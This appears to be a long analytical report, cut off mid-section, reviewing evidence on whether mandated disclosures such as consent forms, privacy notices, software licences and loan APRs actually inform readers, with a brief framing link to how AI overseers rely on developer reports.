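# Evidence that mandated disclosure fails to inform decision-makers

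## What mandated disclosure is and how its success is measured

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty on one party to give another specified information before or during a decision. Lawmakers use it when people face an unfamiliar choice and must deal with a specialist, as a patient does with a surgeon or a borrower with a bank. In this report, the "discloser" is the party that must give the information, and the "reader" is the person it is meant to help, whether or not they read it.

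Four fields have relied heavily on mandated disclosure, each with its own typical document or statement. In medicine, the doctrine of informed consent requires a doctor who proposes prostate surgery to also describe radiation, chemotherapy and watchful waiting. In privacy, the US health-privacy statute HIPAA makes hospitals and pharmacies give patients a notice of how they may use medical records. In lending, the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to state an annual percentage rate (APR), a uniform measure of what a loan costs. In investment, Illinois rules make advisers disclose their past violations and disciplinary actions to clients.

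In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such disclosure duties, including duties on pawnshops, dog breeders, traffic-violator schools and casket sellers. They define mandated disclosure narrowly, as a standard package of information that a lawmaker has chosen in advance for everyone who faces a certain kind of decision. This definition excludes restaurant reviews and a doctor's answers to a patient's own questions. Evidence that these packages fail therefore does not show that information is useless, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider reject that claim.

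The record of mandated disclosure is relevant to artificial intelligence for two reasons. First, under a full-information standard, an AI system's influence on a person is legitimate if that person would accept it when fully informed. This standard assumes that someone can say what it takes to fully inform a person. Second, overseers, the people and bodies with authority to approve, correct or stop an AI system, often have to work from a long technical report by the system's developer.

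### What disclosure is for

Lawmakers usually give two reasons for these duties. One is that people are entitled to make their own decisions about their bodies and their money, and to do so they need facts that only the other side has. A California case shows this reasoning at its most persuasive. Rena Truman's doctor repeatedly urged her to have a Pap smear but never explained what might happen if she refused, and she died of cervical cancer. A dissenting appeal judge had no doubt that she would have taken the $6 test if she had understood what it could find. In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's reading, the state's Supreme Court reasoned the same way.

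The other reason is economic. A seller knows the quality and terms of what it sells, and can profit when the buyer does not. If buyers can compare offers, sellers have to compete on terms they would otherwise hide. The US Federal Trade Commission wrote in 1979 that "information in the hands of consumers facilitates rational purchase decisions". Supporters of the Truth in Lending Act expected borrowers who saw APRs to start shopping sensibly for credit.

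Disclosure meant to protect autonomy has to meet a different standard from disclosure meant to discipline sellers. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it gains no autonomy when other patients read theirs. In a market, at least in principle, a minority of buyers who compare offers may be enough to discipline a seller, and some sellers will improve because the figure is public. A very low reading rate is therefore nearly enough to show that a consent form has failed, whereas a defender of an APR box can still reply that the price of credit is what matters, but then needs to provide some evidence about prices.

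### From delivery to action

In the Truman case, the judge's argument ran straight from telling to deciding. Several things have to happen in between, and a disclosure can fail at any of them:

- **Delivered:** the discloser hands over the required information in time for the decision.
- **Opened:** the reader looks at it.
- **Understood:** the reader grasps what it says, above all any material fact, meaning a fact that would change this reader's decision if they grasped it.
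- **Weighed:** the reader sets the facts against their own aims and the alternatives.
- **Acted on:** the decision follows from that weighing.

A patient who reads the risks, thinks about them and has the operation anyway has passed the last step, which does not require a change of mind. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count it against informed consent that patients rarely change their minds after disclosure. That finding is equally consistent with patients ignoring what doctors tell them and with most recommendations being sound and containing no material fact for the patient in question.

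Let S be the share of readers who end up making an informed decision in this sense. It is the product of five pass rates:

S = d × o × u × w × a

Here d is the share of readers to whom the discloser delivers the information. Each later rate is a share of the people who passed the step before: o is the share who open the information, u the share who understand it, w the share who weigh it, and a the share who act on the result.

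In an invented example, a lender owes 1,000 borrowers a loan disclosure. It delivers the disclosure to 95% of them (950 people), 40% of those open it (380), half of those understand it (190), 60% of those weigh it (114) and 70% of those act on it (80). S, the product of the five rates, is about 8%. None of the rates is below 40%, yet 92% of the borrowers decide without the disclosure's help. Even if a redesign raised understanding from 50% to 90%, S would rise only to about 14%. S can never exceed the smallest of the five rates, so if only one person in a thousand opens a document, even perfect drafting cannot raise S above 0.1%.

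The formula is exact, but researchers seldom measure the conditional rates it requires. In a typical laboratory test, they give everyone the document and tell them to read it. The people who would have opened it unprompted may be better educated or more worried than the whole group, so their comprehension may differ. Multiplying a laboratory comprehension score by an opening rate from the field therefore gives only a rough guess.

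### Which measure belongs to which step

Researchers check delivery by observing the discloser. In a study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, Braddock and colleagues examined conversations between doctors and patients for seven elements, including the alternatives, the risks and benefits, and the uncertainties. Only 9.0% of the decisions met their criteria for completeness, so disclosure to most of these patients was incomplete, whether or not they understood what they were told.

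Click logs and time on page measure whether people open a disclosure. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found that roughly one visitor in a thousand scrolled through a website's standard terms, with a median stay of 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. These logs are much better evidence that people didn't read a disclosure than that they did. Someone who spends half a minute on 2,000 words has not read them, but someone may also leave a page open for ten minutes without reading it.

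Understanding is measured by a comprehension score, the share of test questions about a document that its readers answer correctly, or by a similar measure. The psychologist Richard Rogers reported on detainees who heard the Miranda warnings, the statement of rights that US police must give before questioning a suspect in custody, and had to paraphrase each provision directly after hearing it. With easy wording, 38.5% achieved good comprehension, and with wording at an eighth-to-tenth-grade level, 20.5% did. The detainees had certainly received the warnings and had little need to rely on memory, so the loss occurred at the third step.

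Researchers measure the last two steps by looking at choices. The most reliable method is an experiment that gives the disclosure to a random half of the participants and compares the choices of the two halves. New laws sometimes allow a less controlled comparison. Nattinger and colleagues studied states that had required special disclosures to breast-cancer patients about breast-conserving surgery, and found that use of the surgery rose by 6 to 13% for 3 to 12 months. Such a result measures the effect of all the steps together, but it doesn't show which step is weakest.

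Market outcomes, such as prices and interest rates, are a direct test of whether disclosure achieves its economic purpose. McNeil and colleagues (1979) found that when used-car dealers had to disclose prior use, odometer readings, warranties and safety checks, poor buyers continued to pay more than wealthier buyers, by the same amount as before. But market outcomes also change for other reasons. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a fall in sales of the fattiest products after nutrition labeling became mandatory might reflect changes in taste that began before the rule. Prices can also stay flat because some other change cancelled out a real benefit of disclosure.

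### Why a pass at one step proves little about the next

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a short summary of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book of the same name, gives the example of a mortgage form. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used experiments to design new loan disclosures, which scored well in its laboratory. Those tests measured understanding among people who had the form in front of them and little else to read. At a real closing, the borrower receives at least 50 forms, including the bureau's, in a stack that easily exceeds a hundred pages. The tests could not measure what happens when the other forms also use up the borrower's attention budget, the amount of text a person is willing or able to read for one decision. Ben-Shahar doesn't report how many borrowers skipped the new form, so the example shows a gap in the evidence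 but doesn't prove that the disclosure failed.

A high comprehension score can also mislead if the questions are too literal. In the 1960s the FBI interviewed Yale staff and students after a draft protest. Griffiths and Ayres, who studied the interviews, found that the men knew they could refuse to answer, so they would have scored full marks on a quiz that asked only whether a suspect may stay silent. But they had no idea of the practical consequences of talking, or of what a lawyer might have done for them. They all waived their rights and regretted it once they had learned more.

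People can also read a number correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In another study that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, prospective members of health plans took high hospitalisation rates for pneumonia as a sign that a plan was generous in approving treatment. The figure was meant to reveal plans that had failed to vaccinate.

Inferring understanding from changed behaviour is no safer. In *TMI?*, a review of the book, Bubb (2015) discusses a study of calorie counts on Starbucks menu boards. Average calories per transaction fell by 6%, but survey data showed no statistically significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts. More customers did mention calories, health or nutrition when explaining their purchase. Bubb suggests that the posted numbers may have worked by making calories prominent at the till rather than by informing anybody. A health department could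 be content with that result, but someone who wants people to make informed choices has less reason to be, because the disclosure changed decisions without passing the third step.

### The thesis of Ben-Shahar and Schneider

Ben-Shahar and Schneider make the strongest general claim about this record in the 2010 working paper, their 2011 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, and the 2014 book. They judge mandated disclosure against a benchmark they call full disclosure. According to Bubb, this means information that equips readers to understand and analyse their options and so reach a "well-informed, well-considered decision".

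They compare studies from many fields against that benchmark. The working paper concentrates on credit terms, medical consent and contract fine print, but also covers living wills, hospital report cards, privacy notices, food labels and police warnings. The book's main cases are consumer credit, medical consent and privacy policies. The working paper excludes most securities law on the ground that its main users are experts. Finding similar problems in such different settings suggests a common cause. But although the working paper explains how they searched for statutes, it gives no comparable rule for choosing studies, so we can't tell from it what proportion of disclosures fail.

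They argue that mandated disclosure cannot be fixed, for several reasons. It works only if lawmakers, disclosers and readers all do difficult jobs well, and a lapse by any of them can spoil it. A document that covers a complex decision overloads its reader, while a short one omits things that matter. For example, a borrower cannot tell from an APR whether to prefer a lower rate or a lower monthly payment. Even a good short form competes for attention with all the other disclosures a person receives, which they call the accumulation problem. They add that when lawmakers simplify a disclosure, political pressure makes it grow again. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, their essay in The Regulatory Review, they also reject the idea that intermediaries, who read disclosures for others and pass on a judgment, could rescue the method. They argue that reliable intermediaries replace mandated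 disclosure and do not need it for their work.

The essay also argues from history that if disclosure could work, decades of ingenious attempts would have made it work by now. This argument is weaker than it sounds. Congress simplified the Truth in Lending Act in 1980, and much the same complaints came back after the financial crisis. Those complaints show lasting dissatisfaction, but only a comparison of the earlier and later forms could show whether the later ones informed borrowers any better.

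The strength of the claim also varies. In 2010 the authors wrote that mandated disclosure fails "regularly – though not inevitably". They also wrote near the start of the same paper that failure is inherent in the technique, and near its end that failure is "not inherent to any information regime". By 2014 Ben-Shahar was writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". A survey of failures can support the first statement, but the last depends on the theoretical argument holding everywhere, which critics dispute. Bubb would test disclosures one by one, and a scholar replying in The Regulatory Review points to many situations where they seem to work.

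Much of the disagreement is about what standard disclosure should be held to. According to Bubb, Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede in their book that some studies find better understanding after disclosure, but answer that readers still understand far less than a good decision requires. Hall and colleagues, for instance, mailed patients information about how their health plans paid doctors, followed up by telephone, and repeated the points and quizzed patients until they retained them. Patients' knowledge rose greatly, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count that study as a failure. It was a success relative to what the patients knew beforehand, though it took far more effort than any clinic could spare.

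## Whether people read privacy notices and online terms

The best click logs showing whether people open online documents are for software licences, contracts that sellers write largely for their own protection. There is less field evidence on privacy notices. In *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), the Behavioural Insights Team reported finding no comparable study of how often people open them, so most of the evidence below on privacy notices comes from experiments, surveys and estimates of reading time.

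### What software shoppers clicked on

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used a panel of US households that had agreed to install a program recording every web page they visited. They tracked visits by 45,091 households to the websites of 66 software companies in January 2007. They excluded companies that made buyers click "I agree" to the licence at the checkout, so opening the licence was always optional. A one-second view counted as opening it.

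Bakos and colleagues found that visitors to software retailers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits, or about one in 2,200. Many visitors may not have meant to buy anything, but even in the 5,509 visits where someone began to pay, only five people looked at the licence. Under every definition of a shopper or a visit that the researchers used, at most 0.17% of retail shoppers opened it. In the version published in 2014, which covered 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, they again put the share at one or two shoppers in every thousand. Most of those who opened the licence left long before the eight to ten minutes that a full reading takes.

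Shoppers could also have learned about the terms from somebody else, so Bakos and colleagues looked at visits to 25 consumer and technology sites that might discuss licences. In 148,552 shopping sessions, three people opened a page with information about licence terms.

Surveys that ask people whether they read produce much higher numbers than logs do. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of 92 law students in which 4% of those who bought online said they generally read standard contracts. The Behavioural Insights Team cites a survey in which at most just under 11% of computer security professionals said they always read privacy policies. The gap between surveys and logs is a good reason to distrust self-reports here, though it isn't a clean measure of exaggeration because the documents and the people differ.

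Economists call the idea that a few careful buyers can discipline a seller the informed-minority argument, and one well-known illustration of it assumes that a third of buyers are informed. Bakos and colleagues estimated how large the minority would have to be in their own market. Suppose that good terms, such as a year of free support, cost the seller 20% of the price p, and that an extra copy of the software costs nothing to make. With good terms the seller keeps 0.8p on each sale. With bad terms it keeps all of p but loses every buyer who reads, a share r. Good terms pay only if

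0.8p > (1 − r)p, which means r > 0.2.

The 20% is a rough figure that the researchers took from the prices of support contracts sold separately. Even if it were fifty times too high, the required share of readers would still be 0.4%, more than twice the largest share in the logs.

Concern for its reputation may still keep a seller from offering terrible terms. In an earlier analysis of 647 licences, Marotta-Wurgler found that most favoured sellers more than the law's default rules did, but not all gave buyers only the legal minimum. The logs show that readers were not the ones holding sellers back, at least in this market in 2007.

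Making the terms easier to find doesn't seem to get many more people to read them. In *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2012) used click data on software shoppers and found that making a licence more prominent had almost no effect on how many read it. The few who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

### A social network that asked for first-born children

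Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 people to join it. A "quick join" button let them accept the privacy policy without opening it, and 74% did so. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which was roughly 8,000 words long and would take an average adult 29 to 32 minutes to read.

All participants then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch report that 98% of participants missed these clauses.

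That last figure, which made the study famous, is weaker evidence than the reading times. Sovern, discussing an early version of the paper on a consumer-law blog, wrote that nine students (1.7%) expressed concern about the first-born clause. The 98% therefore seems to count everyone who did not object, including any students who noticed the clause but took it for a joke or assumed that no court would enforce it.

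The setting matters too, because the participants had some reason to trust the site. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, they were undergraduates from one large communication class, and the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop on a "pre-launch evaluation". But the sign-up page put the policy directly in front of them, which probably explains why 26% opened it when almost no software shopper opened a licence.

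One result mildly favours disclosure. People who declined the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted, so some of them may have found something they disliked. The difference may also arise because wary people both read more and refuse more.

Many older adults also accept privacy policies without reading them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch later ran a similar test on people aged 50 and over, with a sample of 500 according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney or another spare organ. York University's *Service agreement sees internet users consenting to give up a kidney* (2022) reports that 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and that those who opened it spent about 70 seconds on it.

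### What it would cost to read everything

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), asked how long an average American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every site they visited, once a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and used audience figures from the ratings company Nielsen for the number of sites. Their central estimate runs as follows:

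- **Time per policy:** 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 10 minutes.
- **Sites visited at work:** 59 a month × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 a year.
- **Sites visited at home:** 112 a month × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 a year.
- **Total:** (467 + 995) × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

The factors 0.66 and 0.74 correct for return visits. Nielsen counted 25 different sites a week at work but only 66 a month, where four weeks of entirely new sites would have made 100. McDonald and Cranor had no annual count, so they assumed that months overlap within a year to the same degree that weeks overlap within a month. This is the softest part of the estimate. But even if people visit only half as many different sites as the calculation assumes, they would still need 122 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table. The inputs yield 244, and that is the figure later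 writers cite.)

Someone who wants to learn something from the policy also probably needs more than ten minutes. In an online test with 212 participants, McDonald and Cranor asked five simple questions, such as whether the policy allowed the company to put the user on a marketing list. With policies of about 2,500 words, the median participant needed 23 to 24 minutes. Their lower estimate, for people who skim each policy for a single fact, was still 154 hours a year.

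Current documents can be far longer. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, measured the combined length of the privacy policies and terms of service of 70 digital services. Reading both took an hour or more for 57 of the services and two hours or more for 34. The documents of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, ran to 123,049 words, or 10.2 hours of reading. Because Obar counted terms of service too, his numbers don't show how much privacy policies alone have grown since 2008.

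Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, said, "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies" (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

### Why not reading can be reasonable

The cost of reading a policy is certain, and the reader pays it immediately. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour of leisure at $4.48, a quarter of the average wage, and an hour at work at $35.86. A ten-minute policy therefore costs about 75 cents at home and $6 at work. Reading is worth it only if

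q × v > c,

where q is the chance that the policy contains a material fact, v is what the better decision would be worth to this reader, and c is the cost of reading. If, to pick a number, one policy in a hundred contains such a fact, then v has to exceed $75 even for someone reading at home.

The value of q is probably small, because users cannot strike out clauses they dislike and can only decide whether to use the service at all. Many services have no close substitute; McDonald and Cranor give Wikipedia as an example. Many clauses also deal with events that will probably never happen. Even an alarming fact is immaterial if the reader would have joined anyway.

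In click logs, people seem to check licences slightly more often when they have more reason for suspicion. Bakos and colleagues found that visitors opened the licences of free software in 0.14% of visits, nearly three times the rate for paid software, and that they were more likely to open the licences of small companies than of large ones. But the rates are so low that this looks more like a tendency among unusual people than a habit of shoppers in general.

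I would not go so far as to call every unread policy a sound decision.

A user has to guess q without having read the document, and a bad guess can go uncorrected for years because people can rarely trace a privacy harm to the policy that permitted it. Reading also has a benefit that goes to others rather than to the individual reader, since more readers would put more pressure on companies.

But having everyone read privacy notices is not attractive either. McDonald and Cranor estimated that the time Americans would spend reading them is worth $781 billion a year, about 37 times the value of the country's online advertising market in 2007.

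Even careful reading may not change much. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) gave large samples of Americans, weighted to match the census, extracts from the policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google that were short enough to finish. Some people saw vague wording and others saw explicit wording. Many read the extracts closely, but the explicit wording appears to have made no difference to their responses.

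Requiring firms to obtain consent doesn't solve the problem, because clicking takes far less effort than reading. European law requires firms to ask before they use tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow a person between sites. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, argued that this requirement is much weaker in practice than on paper, since many people click "I agree" to whatever a website shows them. He favoured combining consent with rules that protect people even after they have agreed, such as a duty to keep their data secure.

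### Shorter notices and layered notices

In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) used a survey experiment to test ways of simplifying privacy notices. These included the drafting techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend as best practice, and warning boxes that alert people to the least expected parts of a policy. They concluded that "none of the simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016). One outcome they measured was respondents' willingness to disclose personal information, according to the abstract of an earlier draft in *Privacy Boilerplate* (2015).

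This result seriously weakens the case for simplifying disclosures, the usual proposed fix, especially because a warning box takes only seconds to read. But it comes from one experiment, and the survey respondents may have cared less about the outcome than people choosing a bank or a doctor. In written testimony to Congress, Ben-Shahar (2017) said his research showed that simplified privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. A survey of consumers cannot support his claim about companies, which might change a practice to avoid having to describe it in a warning box.

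Another remedy is the layered notice, which gives a short summary first and links to the full policy, so that people can choose how much to read. EU regulators recommend this format and advise companies to use the first layer to describe the data processing that affects people most or would surprise them.

Many people shown a layered notice never reach the second layer. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies* (McDonald and others, 2009) compared three formats across the policies of six companies, measuring how accurately and quickly people answered questions. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (Brackin, 2026) summarises the study as finding that layered notices can effectively hide information a user is looking for when the summary leaves it out. Someone who checks the summary for data sales and finds nothing may reasonably stop there. Layering can therefore raise the share of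 people who open some part of a notice while lowering the share who learn the fact that matters to them.

Some simple designs do change behaviour. Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, cite research in which clear, standardised and prominent banners led more people to opt out of data collection. Such banners put the choice on the screen, which is easier to act on than a better description of a choice offered elsewhere.

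### When a short notice is only part of the story

US bank privacy notices are a good test of whether brevity and a uniform layout are enough to make a notice effective. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires banks to give customers a privacy notice, and regulators designed a two-page standard version, which they tested on consumers. Its main feature is a table that lists up to seven purposes for sharing data and states whether the customer can limit each one.

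Xian and colleagues collected the privacy policies of more than 2,000 of the largest US banks between October 2024 and January 2025. They found that 45.3% of the banks had more than one policy, most often the standard notice plus a general or mobile policy. Of the banks with more than one, 55.2% (about a quarter of all the banks in the study) said in the standard notice that they did not share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy.

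Most of these banks may have told the truth. The standard notice covers only "nonpublic personal information" connected with financial products, such as a customer's income. It does not cover data from cookies on the bank's website, and California's privacy law requires a separate disclosure for some of that data. Each document can be accurate within its own scope. But a customer who reads only the standard notice and understands all of it may believe that the bank shares nothing with advertisers, and would still get full marks on a comprehension test of that notice.

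Xian and colleagues studied documents and website controls, not customers, so they did not measure how many people form the false belief. The number may be small, since few people open such notices. The result matters more for people who do try to read them. Opening the short notice is now less useful than it was when the form was new, because a customer also has to find the other policies, and the combined text typically requires a college reading level.

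California's law lets people opt out of the sale and sharing of their data without reading each site's privacy notice. They can set their browser once to send an opt-out signal, the Global Privacy Control, to every site they visit, and businesses covered by the law must honour it. The protection depends on enforcement, however. Xian and colleagues found that some banks ignored the signal even though they disclosed selling or sharing data.

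### Would moving the facts into the main text help?

Brackin, an independent researcher, writes that many companies describe a practice in specific terms only in a section headed "California Residents" or "EU/UK Users", and use vague language in the general part of the document. Someone in Ohio might skip the California section and miss the only plain statement that the company sells user data, even though it sells theirs too.

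Brackin audited 123 major companies and identified 282 possible instances at 77 of them (62.6%). A stricter count, limited to kinds of data practice that human annotators had already labelled in an established collection of policies, gave 138 instances at 54 companies (44%). Brackin chose the companies deliberately rather than at random, so neither percentage applies to companies in general.

Under the proposed remedy, "universal substantive disclosure", companies would state in the main text every practice that affects all users, and use regional sections only for procedures, such as how a Californian can opt out. Brackin defends this proposal on grounds of autonomy, fairness and truthfulness. If a company sells their facial data, a Texan and an Illinoisan have the same interest in knowing about it, whatever remedies their states provide. A reader who finds a practice described plainly only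 under "Illinois" will naturally assume that it doesn't happen elsewhere. This last argument is the strongest, because it holds even for somebody who reads the whole policy.

Brackin argues mainly about where a fact should appear, which weakens the objection that a fuller main text would make an already unread document worse. A company could move a sentence from the California section to the main part without adding a word. In practice, though, companies might well copy the sentence and leave the original where it was, so readers would have to read both.

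The bigger problem is that nobody has yet measured the behaviour the proposal depends on. Brackin infers that users skip sections labelled for other places from research on how people navigate by headings, and calls the work "hypothesis-generating". If three-quarters of users never open the policy and the rest spend 73 seconds on it, as in the NameDrop figures, moving a fact from word 7,000 to word 3,000 will help almost nobody, though moving it into the first 300 words might help.

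A fair test would randomly give people outside California one of two versions of the same policy, one that states the sale of their data in the main text and one that states it only in the California section. Researchers would let people decide whether to open the policy, record how far they got, and then ask them whether the company sells their data. The proposal would inform people only if those given the main-text version answered correctly more often, with people who never opened the policy included in the comparison.

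## Whether patients and research participants understand consent forms

People who join a medical study usually get a form to read, a staff member to explain it and a chance to ask questions. Software shoppers get no such help, so consent forms are better than online terms for studying the third step, understanding. The best evidence comes from research rather than ordinary treatment, because an ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board, or IRB) must approve a study's written form in advance, and researchers can then compare versions.

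*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of comprehension studies, describes understanding among patients in general as limited. But a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation doesn't have to understand random assignment or placebos, as a trial participant does. Not every finding about comprehension in clinical trials therefore applies to the consent forms hospitals use before surgery.

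### What a form contains and how researchers test it

US rules require a research consent form to state the study's purpose, procedures and expected length, and its foreseeable risks and benefits. The form must also describe the alternatives and how confidentiality will be protected, say whom to contact, and state that taking part is voluntary. In many trials it also has to explain randomisation, in which chance decides which treatment each person gets, and placebos, which are treatments with no active ingredient.

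*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consent forms for the large COVID-19 vaccine trials averaged over 8,000 words. The average consent form is written at an 11th-grade reading level, but 54% of US adults read below a sixth-grade level.

A typical comprehension question comes from START, a trial that compared early with deferred treatment for HIV. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms* (2017), Grady, Touloumi and colleagues asked participants how the researchers would decide who went into which group. The options were what each participant wants, a random method like flipping a coin, what the researchers think is best for each participant, whether the participant can pay, and "I do not know".

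People find it easier to pick an answer from a list than to produce it themselves. The review *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) found that people were less likely to show that they knew the study's purpose or to name a risk when the questions were open-ended. The timing of the test also affects the result. Some researchers tested people within minutes of the consent discussion, and others waited more than five years. A late test mostly measures memory, and a person may have weighed a risk properly and since forgotten it.

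People can also raise their scores by using common sense. Matsui, Lie and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms*, gave members of a Japanese genetic study a list of true and false statements. About nine in ten rejected the claim that anybody could look up participants' names, which a sensible person would reject without reading the form. Only 35% to 45% recognised that their personal information might become public despite the researchers' intentions, fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. An average over items like these is a poor measure of whether people learned the facts they couldn't have guessed.

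### What participants understand and what they miss

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies of people asked to join clinical trials, or of their parents or guardians. They left out studies that tried to improve the consent process, so their figures describe ordinary practice.

| Item | Share who understood it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
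| Voluntary nature of participation | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Potential risks and side-effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Uncertainty of the treatment's success | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2% |
| Ability to name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

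On these figures, at most about half of participants understood every item, and probably a good deal fewer.

The well-understood items are mostly things people could work out from ordinary life, such as that they can leave. Patients do not expect randomisation, since doctors normally choose the treatment they think best. It is also material to anyone who would refuse to let chance decide their treatment. The two rows on risk differ because a person can know that a drug has side-effects without being able to name one, which makes the risk hard to weigh.

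People can also know they have a right without feeling free to use it. In the Japanese study, almost everyone knew that participation was voluntary, yet about a quarter felt some pressure to take part.

Participants do sometimes understand randomisation. *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not* covers 80 men who had accepted or declined a place in a trial of surgery versus radiotherapy for prostate cancer. More than 80% answered correctly on randomisation, but fewer than half did so on five other items about the trial's risks, its unproven nature and insurance. Because surgery and radiotherapy are so different, it may be easier to see that something has to determine which one each patient gets.

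*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later review of 117 studies, reports much more extreme results than the 2015 review. It estimates that 97.5% of participants understood confidentiality, 39.4% understood randomisation and only 4.8% understood placebo. The confidence interval for placebo, 4.4% to 5.2%, is about as narrow as if 11,000 people had answered the same question, but the studies asked different questions of different groups of patients. The 2015 figures, which have wide intervals, are therefore a safer guide. Both reviews found that participants understood placebo and randomisation least.

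Tam and colleagues also looked for a trend and found no significant change in understanding of any item over 30 years. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument from history lacked this kind of comparison over time, but the finding doesn't show that improvement is impossible. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may already be as high as it can get, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a gain.

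### A trial of three consent forms

Emanuel and colleagues started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention study with 2,366 participants. They cut it to 14 pages by removing repetition, shortening sentences, choosing simpler words, and adding tables of risks and timelines of clinic visits. A health-literacy firm then edited it further. The researchers also made a three-page version from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had drafted in 2024.

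The researchers recruited 334 US adults from a survey panel, with extra places for people without a high-school diploma and for ethnic minorities. They randomly gave each person one of the forms and asked them to imagine being a patient considering the study. Participants read the form on a screen, with a timer on every page to encourage full reading, and couldn't go back. They then answered 14 questions without the form in front of them.

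| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Mean comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
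| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |

Readers of the medium form answered 11.1 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.7 for the short form and 9.2 for the long form. The differences between the medium form and each of the other two were statistically significant, but the difference between the short and long forms was not.

The first gap doesn't prove that long forms confuse people. The medium form had 44% fewer words than the long one, but it also had a reading level nearly five grades lower, tables, timelines and professional editing. Any of these differences could have produced the extra 13.6 percentage points. Emanuel and colleagues write that length is not necessarily what maximises comprehension, and they credit the plain language, tables and graphics.

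The medium and short forms offer the fairest comparison of length in this trial, since their reading levels were less than one grade apart and both used tables and timelines. Readers of the medium form, which had almost three times as many words, scored ten points higher. This result favours more text, up to a point. The most likely reason is that the three-page short form had to leave things out or cover them quickly. Of its readers, 14.5% wanted more information about the study's procedures, compared with 2.9% of long-form readers.

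The setting was hypothetical. Healthy people may read more closely than patients in a clinic because they know a test is coming, or less closely because they have nothing at stake. The page timers also pushed people through the second step, opening and reading the form. In practice, a 21-page form might lose most of its readers at that step.

The researchers also did not preregister the trial, meaning they did not publicly file their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. They explain that they began the trial before the journal required this. Readers therefore have to trust that the researchers predicted beforehand that the medium form would do best. The main result is a large difference in a simple total score, so it probably doesn't come from picking a favourable analysis. The figures for single questions are less reliable because the researchers ran many comparisons without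 correcting for how many they ran.

Emanuel and colleagues also found two limits to the benefits of redesigning the form. The medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, the people whom plain language should help most. Better understanding also did not detectably change participants' hypothetical decisions about joining the study. About 19% of those who read the medium or the short form said they would probably join, compared with 29% of those who read the long form, but the difference was not statistically significant.

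### Tests with people who were really joining a study

START was a much larger test, in people with HIV who had a real decision to make. Grady and colleagues randomly assigned 154 clinics in 21 countries to use either a standard consent form of 5,927 words or a concise one of 1,821 words. After signing the form, 4,229 people completed the survey.

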